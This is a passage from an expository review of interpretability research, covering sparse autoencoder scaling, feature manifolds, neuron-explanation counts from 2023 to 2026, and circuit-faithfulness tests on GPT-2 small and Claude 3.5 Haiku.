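*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple reason why the returns might diminish in this way. Suppose that each concept needs one latent and that some concepts are much more common than others. An SAE with n latents does best by representing the n most common concepts, so each additional latent covers a rarer concept. If the frequency of the concept ranked i is proportional to i^−(1+a), the remaining error falls as n^−a. GPT-4's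 exponent of 0.163 would then mean that the ten-millionth concept is about 14 times rarer than the millionth. Templeton and colleagues found some direct evidence for this explanation, in that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of how often they occur.

To learn a rare concept, an SAE needs training data that contains it as well as enough latents. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) points out that a collection of U independent activations has a (1 − p)^U chance of missing a concept that occurs with probability p. For a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, the chance of missing it is 37% with a million activations and 0.005% with ten million. Training repeatedly on the same activations helps an SAE fit the concepts they contain, but can't add one that is missing. In the paper's experiments, reconstruction improved quickly as small collections grew and then levelled off.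 More data would therefore soon stop lowering the average error, though it might still add rare concepts that hardly affect the average.

The most important finding for the coverage gap is that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues found this when they trained SAEs, with k fixed at 32, on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The exponent was also worse for larger models, so each increase in dictionary size helped less. If a future model had half of GPT-4's exponent, halving the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows would take about 5,000 times as many latents, instead of the 71 times needed for GPT-4.

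A larger model has longer vectors and may use more features on each token, so a fixed k of 32 latents may suit a small model better than a large one. Raising k would recover some of the lost accuracy but make each token's explanation longer. Until someone repeats the comparison with k growing alongside the model, it is hard to know how much of the worse scaling comes from the models and how much from fixing k.

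The first section measured the unexplained amount as N × (1 − s), where N is how much there is to explain and s is the share explained. If s is the variance explained, a sixteenfold larger dictionary reduces the unexplained share of GPT-4's activations by only a sixth. Even with that reduction, the unexplained amount would grow if the next model contained more than about 20% more to explain.

Gao and colleagues also reported that many random activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning. An explanation can also score well even when it is too broad. In earlier work, an explanation that covered every use of "stop" got a high score for a feature that responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation included all the cases where the feature responded, but also many where it did not.

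A stricter test replaces the latents with their explanations. For each latent in GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues had a program write a simple pattern of tokens and used the pattern to predict when the latent would be active. They fed these predictions through the decoder and back into the model, which then predicted text better than would be expected from pairs of neighbouring tokens alone. That baseline is easy to beat, and GPT-2 small is far less capable than GPT-4. However, the program could find only very simple patterns, and better explanations would have preserved more of the model's performance.

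### What the dictionaries leave out

Gao and colleagues had expected the error to keep falling towards zero, because a large enough SAE can reproduce anything, and were surprised that the formula fitted much better with a floor. They suggested that activations mix components that have a clear structure with others closer to random noise. To see the effect of noise, they trained SAEs on random vectors of 768 numbers and got an exponent of about 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of the same length from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes 14 times as many latents at an exponent of 0.26, and over 30 million times as many at 0.04. No feasible experiment could distinguish such slow improvement from a floor.

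Engels and colleagues examined the reconstruction error of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations and tried to predict the error on each one by multiplying the original activation by a fixed matrix. About half of the error was predictable in this way, which would not be the case if the errors were random. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly as smaller ones did.

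The predictable part of the error, called linear error, suggests that SAEs miss whole groups of directions in the activations. Some of these directions probably belong to features that a larger dictionary could learn. The rest, called nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the two Gemma models as the dictionaries grew more than tenfold with the number of active latents held fixed. If that trend continues, even an infinitely large dictionary would still have all of today's nonlinear error and some linear error.

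The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features of the usual sort. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed it less accurately, and its features were less interpretable. But the nonlinear part still matters to the model's performance, as both parts damaged next-token prediction roughly in proportion to their size.

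A slower procedure that searches for the best scores for each activation reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model reduced it more, which suggests that some of what looks unstructured at one layer has a clearer structure earlier on. This is mildly encouraging, though the explanation then depends on several layers at once.

### Features that lie on curves

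An SAE represents every feature as a single direction, with more or less of the concept along it, but some concepts don't fit this form. Researchers have found circular arrangements in language models for concepts that repeat in a cycle, and other features that lie on curved surfaces. A feature whose possible values form a curve or surface like this is called a feature manifold.

Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs divided the circle into arcs and used different latents for each arc. Adding latents allowed shorter arcs and slightly lowered the loss, and this continued for dozens of latents. The SAEs reconstructed the points well, but they used dozens of latents to represent one concept.

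In a real model, these latents would take up space in the dictionary that could go to rare concepts. Suppose again that the frequency of concept i is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and that giving a concept m latents reduces its error to m^(−b). Total error is lowest when one more latent would reduce it by the same amount whichever concept it went to. Concept i then gets a number of latents proportional to i^(−(1+a)/(1+b)). If b is larger than a, each concept is soon reconstructed well enough that additional latents go to new concepts. If b is smaller than a, common concepts keep getting many of the additional latents, and the number of concepts found grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)), where n is the total number of latents. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would cover only 5.4 times as many concepts.

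A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed just one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The researchers left open whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features in a language model. When the toy features varied in strength as well as position, however, the SAEs soon stopped dividing them among more latents. If real features behave like that, manifolds may waste few latents.

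Zaher and colleagues addressed the question in 2026 with a much larger study of real SAEs, analysing 844 from Gemma Scope that covered all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they measured how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew. They then used a separate set of activations to measure the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the surface on which the layer's activations lie. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the surface. Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a plane that touches it.

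The shape predicted how much larger dictionaries helped. Curvature alone accounted for 93% of the differences between layers in how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew in Gemma 2 9B, and 98% in Gemma 2 2B. Both curvature and the error change with depth, so the match might have reflected only each layer's position. To check, the researchers left out whole blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their results from the remaining layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together still explained 83% of the differences in one model and 96% in the other, more than any formula based on depth.

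The measures of shape rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary intrinsic dimension and curvature separately. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents and between 256 and 4,096 latents in total. For surfaces with seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as the number of latents grew, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error that remained with the largest SAEs, curvature explained 51% and intrinsic dimension 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

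This has a geometric reason. A few latents added together can produce only points on a flat plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The gap between that plane and a curved surface is small near the point where they touch, but it grows with the square of the distance from that point. To follow a d-dimensional surface as it curves in every direction, an SAE may need as many as d + d(d + 1)/2 active latents. At the layers where the researchers could estimate a floor, d was between about 15 and 26. Even at 15, the formula gives 135 active latents, compared with the 50 they used in their main comparison.

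The evidence for an actual floor in language models is much weaker than the evidence that shape affects the rate of improvement. Gemma Scope has enough dictionary sizes to estimate a floor at only six layers, three in each of two models from the same family. The layers with higher curvature and dimension had higher floors, as predicted, but three layers would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and both sets of three would do so one time in 36. By the growth rate that Gao and colleagues measured, the largest SAEs, with a million latents, also got only about a quarter of the training tokens they needed. That could make the error level off too early.

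In their main text, Zaher and colleagues claim only that the error shrinks very slowly at the dictionary sizes people can train. In an appendix, they argue that curvature would leave an error even with infinitely many latents. That conflicts with the earlier paper by Gao and colleagues, which seems right on this point. An infinite dictionary could contain a latent pointing exactly at every possible activation, however curved the surface, and would then have no error. But it would divide the surface into ever smaller pieces, like the circle in the toy experiment, so the last part of the error would disappear without anyone learning a new concept.

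## The share of neurons that have an explanation

A sparse autoencoder replaces a model's neurons with new units, which researchers then try to interpret. Researchers can instead interpret the model's existing neurons and count how many have an explanation. This count is more directly relevant to the coverage gap than variance explained is, because it concerns meaning as well as reconstruction. The two most quoted figures are 1.7% for GPT-2 XL in 2023 and about 90% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, in October 2026. The difference between them can't be read as progress, because researchers changed what they counted and how they counted it.

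### How OpenAI scored explanations in 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. ITC.ua's *GPT-4 вивчає логіку GPT-2 у дослідженні OpenAI* describes the three steps. GPT-4 first received passages of text with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what made the neuron fire. It then used the explanation alone to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Finally, a program scored the explanation by comparing the predictions with the real activations. The score was essentially a correlation, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant the explanation was no help.

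In OpenAI's paper, 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had explanations that scored above 0.7. The score is a correlation, so at 0.7 the predictions account for about half of the variation in a neuron's activation (0.7² = 0.49). OpenAI calculated it on a mixture of random passages and passages where the neuron fired most strongly. On random passages alone, only 0.2% of neurons passed the same threshold, so the explanations described a neuron's strongest responses much better than its typical behaviour. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes 1.7% as the result by the project's "most generous measure".

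The score measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activity, not whether the neuron has a single meaning. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly for two unrelated things, each of which makes up 1% of the tokens. An explanation that lists both could score 1, even though the neuron is polysemantic. An explanation that perfectly describes only one of them would score 0.70, which is OpenAI's threshold. Overly broad explanations score lower. If a neuron fires on 1% of tokens, and its explanation covers those tokens plus another 4% on which the neuron is silent, the score is 0.44.

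A low score did not prove that a neuron was impossible to understand. OpenAI also had people write explanations, and these scored poorly too, according to ITC.ua. Polysemantic neurons were one possible reason. OpenAI also suggested that a model might use concepts that people have no words for, and its method required short explanations in ordinary language.

In equally discouraging work that year, Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer model, and the median neuron scored zero because the rater could not even guess at a meaning. Results like these made SAEs attractive, but these two came from models that were small or old even in 2023.

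### The cat and car neuron, reread

Nick Cammarata helped write "Zoom In" in 2020 and started OpenAI's neuron project in 2023. According to Hyperdimensional, he came away pessimistic about interpretability. On 15 October 2026, he published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, arguing that he and most of the field had misread the evidence.

His main example is the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. If so, it should respond to other V shapes, and it does fire for fox faces, the corners of pool tables and the nose of a bullet train. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail, according to Hindustan Times, and round shapes inhibit it. The 2020 paper also listed cat legs, which a V shape explains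 less obviously.

On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they have in common. This more modest claim gives a reason why the two share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still can't tell whether the image contains a cat or a car.

SAEs are another way to handle such neurons, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used them to split some of the neurons in this same model. The two readings can both be right, because an SAE might divide the V-shape neuron into a cat part and a car part even if the network had a good reason to combine them.

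Cammarata calls this reason recursive generalization. During training, a neuron learns one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead put unrelated things into the same neuron. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already described other ways for a neuron to have several meanings without superposition, but recursive generalization also describes how a neuron acquires its meanings.

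In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes another case from the essay. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr". It also fired on some Bengali text and on some web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the Bengali fitted the pattern once he translated it.

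This is persuasive for that neuron, because decoding has a definite answer and the decoded text could have been different. Looking for a common theme is riskier. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which Italy produces. The example shows that a seemingly random list can have a hidden theme, but a clever reader could also easily find a theme in a list that really is random. A theme counts as evidence only if it also predicts when the neuron does not fire. Italy produces thousands of other things, and if the neuron did not fire for most of them, "things Italy produces" would be the wrong explanation.

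Cammarata also thinks researchers were wrong to expect neurons to correspond to nouns, such as "car". He now regards a neuron as a gate that lets some information through to later parts of the network and blocks the rest. He reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Such a neuron looks polysemantic if researchers describe it by listing the objects instead of the pose they share.

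### The counts from 2026

Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and examined a random sample of 500 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of them to have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference from 1.7%.

The estimate for Qwen3-32B is higher. In what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Head Topics notes that these figures depend on the chosen thresholds.

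Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, an open model far larger than Qwen3-32B. He also found little difference between ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each token. The Kimi K3 claim matters most for the coverage gap because it is the only one about a model near frontier size, but it is also the hardest to assess. The essay left the language-model experiments to a technical companion paper, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026). Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

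He argues that size helps in two ways. Larger models have more neurons, so each one can specialise in something narrower and easier to recognise. He describes one that tracks the righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he has found. Each explained neuron also limits what the neurons connected to it could mean, so the work should get easier over time, like a jigsaw puzzle.

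The rise from 70% in GPT-2 XL to 90% in Qwen3-32B is weak evidence for this argument. Qwen3-32B has about 20 times as many parameters, but it is also several years newer, has a different architecture and was trained on far more text. Cammarata himself lists bad architectures and poor training data among the possible causes of messy neurons in early models. Improvements in either could explain the rise even if size had no effect.

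Narrower neurons may also take more work to find and check. A neuron that fires once in a million tokens gives a researcher only about ten examples in ten million tokens of text. Larger models also have more neurons to explain. If 30% of GPT-2 XL's neurons lack one main meaning, that is about 92,000 neurons. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 10% without one main meaning come to about 330,000 poles. That is about three and a half times as many, even though the share is a third as large.

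### Why 1.7% and 90% do not form a series

thezvi thinks the essay is good work but warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not an apples-to-apples comparison. The figure for GPT-2 XL from 2026 helps to show why, because it shares a model with the first estimate and a method, at least broadly, with the last.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
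| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Criterion | Explanation predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, with small offshoots allowed |
| Judge | GPT-4 predictions, scored by a program | Cammarata with modern AI tools | Preliminary audit with modern AI tools |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% in the share of its neurons that have an explanation comes entirely from changes in the researchers, their tools and their standards. Some of the rise must be real progress, since a modern model can decode Base64 or recognise a social cue that GPT-4 would have missed in 2023. The rest may come from an easier criterion.

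The "iy" neuron has one main function and some related ones under the 2026 criterion. The 2023 criterion requires an explanation that predicts when the neuron fires, and "the letters iy" would miss every case of "do it yourself". In Cammarata's approach, a neuron with two or three grouped meanings can count as one thing because the network apparently treats those meanings as similar. But "iy" and "do it yourself" have little in common, even if each step between them is small.

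Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made this objection soon after the essay came out. IBTimes UK reports that he considers the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He is right that the choice of criterion affects the result. In the 2023 study, changing only the passages used for scoring reduced the share of explained neurons from 1.7% to 0.2%.

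The change of unit from neurons to poles makes a smaller difference. Activations in GPT-2 XL never fall below about −0.17, so in practice each neuron has only a positive pole. Qwen3-32B computes each activation by multiplying two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and it makes sense to examine the two poles separately. Counting poles also makes a high score easier to reach. A neuron that fires positively for legal language and negatively for recipes would count as one polysemantic neuron, but as two poles with one main job each. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles meet that standard in only 81% of neurons, and in many of those the two jobs would still be different.

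### What a like-for-like test would involve

In 2023 OpenAI released its code, explanations and data on GPT-2 XL's neurons, so the basic comparison would not be difficult. Researchers could take Cammarata's 500 neurons, give the 2023 and 2026 explanations to the same modern AI model, and have it predict activations on passages that were not used to produce either set. If 5% of the old explanations and 30% of the new ones scored above 0.7, better explanations would account for 25 percentage points of progress, and the stronger predicting model for about three. The other 40 points, up to Cammarata's 70%, would reflect his looser criterion.

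The test should report results on random passages separately, since most of the explanations that passed in 2023 fell below the threshold on those. It should also include fake neurons, which researchers could make by combining the activations of two neurons with unrelated meanings and presenting the result to the auditor as one neuron. If the auditor found "one main job" in half of the fakes, finding it in 70% of the real neurons would mean very little. If the auditor found it in almost none of the fakes, Nanda's objection would be much weaker.

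Testing the claim about size would require several models that differ mainly in size, such as those in the Gemma 3 family. The same auditor could examine a random sample of neurons from each, without knowing which model a neuron came from. If Cammarata's argument is right, the share of clean neurons would rise steadily with size.

Without results of this kind, the case depends mainly on striking examples and on audits whose details outsiders cannot check. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" seems too harsh for the V-shape neuron, which anyone with InceptionV1 can test on new images, but it is a fairer description of the step from individual examples to nearly all the neurons in a model with trillions of parameters.

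### From labelled neurons to an understood model

Even an accurate explanation for every neuron would leave much of a model unexplained. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' "inner workings". He thinks the essay makes the field look more advanced to the public than it is.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not contradict each other, because describing a neuron is much less than understanding what the network does with it. Qwen3-32B has about 33 billion weights, or 20,000 for every neuron. A description might explain when a neuron fires, but the weights determine which other neurons make it fire and what it changes in turn. Hilton's figure is best taken as a judgement about how far researchers still have to go, because "inner workings" have no agreed unit and no one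 could measure the share understood to a hundredth of a percent.

*Head Topics* reports that Nanda similarly argues that full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect to form circuits. *Media Monitor* reports that he finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture of interpretability.

A count of neurons also leaves out whole parts of the model. About a quarter of Qwen3-32B's weights are outside the MLP layers that contain its neurons, mostly in attention. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP layers as already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need different methods for attention and for the residual stream.

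Cammarata concedes much of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that the news was not a full solution. He says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on modern language models soon.

Cammarata also argues, more ambitiously, that explaining the whole network may be easier than searching it for one concept that matters to safety. "Deception", for instance, might be a rough name for many smaller mechanisms, which researchers would recognise only after explaining the neurons around them. If so, progress on the coverage gap would also narrow the adequacy gap. He says the idea that this might be most of what researchers need is highly speculative.

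It would at least require explanations of many neurons acting together. In the forum post discussed in the first section, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 21.5% of its neurons on each token. At the same rate, about 350,000 of Qwen3-32B's neurons would contribute to each token. If 2 to 4% of those were unexplained, as in Cammarata's audit, nobody would yet understand what between 7,000 and 14,000 of them do.

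## The share of a model's behaviour that circuits explain

Circuit studies go beyond single neurons to examine how several components work together to produce a model's behaviour. They bear on the coverage gap, and some report a percentage. The best-known figures are 87%, for one task in GPT-2 small in 2022, and about 25%, for prompts that researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Both are easy to mistake for the share of a model that researchers have explained.

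### How researchers test a circuit

Someone who proposes a circuit claims that certain components carry out a task and that the rest of the model hardly matters for it. Researchers usually test this claim by ablation, disabling the other components and checking whether the model can still do the task. They disable a component by overwriting its activation while the model runs, and they have to choose the replacement value.

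Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on the activation's usual value, so a zero can disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of related prompts, which removes the information that varies between the prompts while keeping what they share.

In activation patching, also called resample ablation, the replacement comes from one other prompt. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers run the same sentence with three unrelated names, copy one component's activation from that run into the original, and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" weakens. If it weakens a lot, the component carried information about the names, and the model's answer depended on that information.

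Overwriting a component's whole output affects everything that reads it. A more precise intervention changes only what one component passes to another, called an edge, or what passes along a whole path from input to output. In 2022 the nonprofit Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, a stricter test that uses paths. The researcher first writes down what information each path should carry. If a path carries only the fact that the second name is repeated, an activation from any other sentence with a repeated second name should work equally well. The researcher swaps in activations from such sentences at random, and if the hypothesis is correct, the model's performance should stay about the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often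 makes the test impractical.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for a good circuit. Let F(M) be the whole model's average score on a task, and F(C) its score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so that it does the task about as well as the whole model. It is complete if |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of its components, so that the circuit and the model still score about the same after researchers remove the same components from both. It is minimal if, for each component, there is some set K of the circuit's other components such that removing the component along with K gives a substantially different score from removing K alone.

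A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. For example, a model may have two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one of them has a faithful circuit. But if that sub-circuit is removed from both the proposed circuit and the model, the proposed circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still does the task with the other one. Checking completeness exactly means testing the removal of every possible subset of the circuit's components, and a circuit with 26 components has about 67 million subsets. Theorists have since studied how hard such searches are in general.

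### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to the sentence about Mary and John. They called the task indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives the drink. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

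They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56).

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each has its own pattern of which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. Starting from the output and working backwards, Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together follow a simple procedure:

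1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Induction heads reach the same result by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this on to the end of the sentence. They mostly transmit where the repeated name first stood, and to a lesser extent which name it was.
3. Name mover heads read the earlier names, avoid the repeated one, and copy the other, "Mary", to the output.

Tests of individual heads supported these roles. When the researchers calculated what a name mover would output if it attended to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

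With all other attention heads ablated and every MLP layer left running, the 26 heads produced a logit difference of about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. This made the right name about 22 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full model. When the researchers disabled every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit depends on a large part of the network that the study did not explain.

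The circuit also failed the hardest completeness test. It matched the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both. When they searched for the sets whose removal would most separate the two, they found a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score. Redundancy is one cause of such differences. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The final circuit includes eight of these backup heads, but the search still found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently.

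The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. The error rate was 0.4% with a control sentence that repeated John instead. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

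### How the 87% depends on the test

Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2024 with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which is closer to the original claim, the median score rose well above 100%. Such a score means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, presumably because some of the excluded connections reduce that advantage. Replacing mean ablation with activation patching lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these changes gave individual scores below zero.

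A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing its result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores on the real data when they divided first.

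Averages also hide how much the circuit's accuracy varies between prompts. On some sentences it reproduced far too little of the model's preference and on others far too much, in a few cases tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average close to 100% while failing to match the model on many individual sentences.

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer whose weights they knew exactly, because a compiler had produced them from a program. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation erases that information and breaks the model, so by that method the edge belongs in the circuit, but patching from another input changes nothing, which leaves the edge out. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, zero ablation tests what makes the model produce a name at all,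 while mean ablation holds that fixed and tests how the model picks the right name.

Faithfulness scores from different papers can't be combined to track the coverage gap over time. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known circuit studies and found that no two used the same method. Benchmarks with fixed tasks avoid this problem by prescribing one method. Researchers also still return to GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used indirect object identification in that model again, partly because it allowed a comparison with earlier circuit findings.

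### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attention heads are large components that do different things in different texts. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits made of features instead of heads, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model at the time.

The method uses a transcoder. Whereas an SAE reproduces the activation it reads, a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP step and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. If x is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features at that layer have the activations

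a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

and the predicted MLP output adds up the contributions of features from layer ℓ and all earlier layers:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, for ℓ′ from 1 to ℓ

A cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers at once, which shortens the chains that a person has to follow. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But a step that the real model carries out over several layers may appear in the graph as a single jump.

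Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Including easy tokens would presumably have raised the figure, and including the original's mistakes might have lowered it. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, while the one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. This fits the finding from SAEs that larger models need larger dictionaries.

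A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original only because the researchers have put back everything they could not explain, so the match is not evidence that the features account for the model's behaviour. Error nodes also have no inputs, so the researchers cannot trace the causes of an output back past them.

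An attribution graph shows how the active features in this corrected model influence one another and the output. Each edge's strength is the source feature's activation times the weight connecting it to its target. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its score before the activation threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph and then group related features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

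*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised the sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the paper's graph of the computation, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use both the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

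The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

More general checks gave weaker results. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature and measured the effects one layer later, the effects in the corrected replacement model and the original model had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The researchers conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

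### Why a quarter of prompts is not a quarter of behaviour

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This admission is useful for judging how often the method fails, but a quarter would be far too high an estimate of how much of Haiku's behaviour anyone understands.

The quarter is a share of the prompts the researchers chose to try, not of what people ask Haiku. With the same model and tools, they might have reported success on most prompts if they had tried only questions about state capitals, or on none if they had tried only long contracts. They then chose their published case studies from the successes. They also judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying", and they say the share is difficult to measure precisely.

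"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that even its successful case studies explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In its study of rhyming couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before it starts the line that will end with that word. Such features appeared in only about half of the poems examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan the rhyme or the transcoder missed the plan, and the study could not determine which.

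Some failures occur because the method copies the model's attention patterns. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph shows that the model read from option B, but not the important part, which is why it read from there. Anthropic later extended the method to cover attention. Unusual text causes a different failure. When the researchers scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

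This also matters for the adequacy gap. A graph can reveal an unexpected problem, but Lindsey and colleagues see a significant chance that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. They conclude that finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Models trained to have small circuits

A different approach is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to examine.

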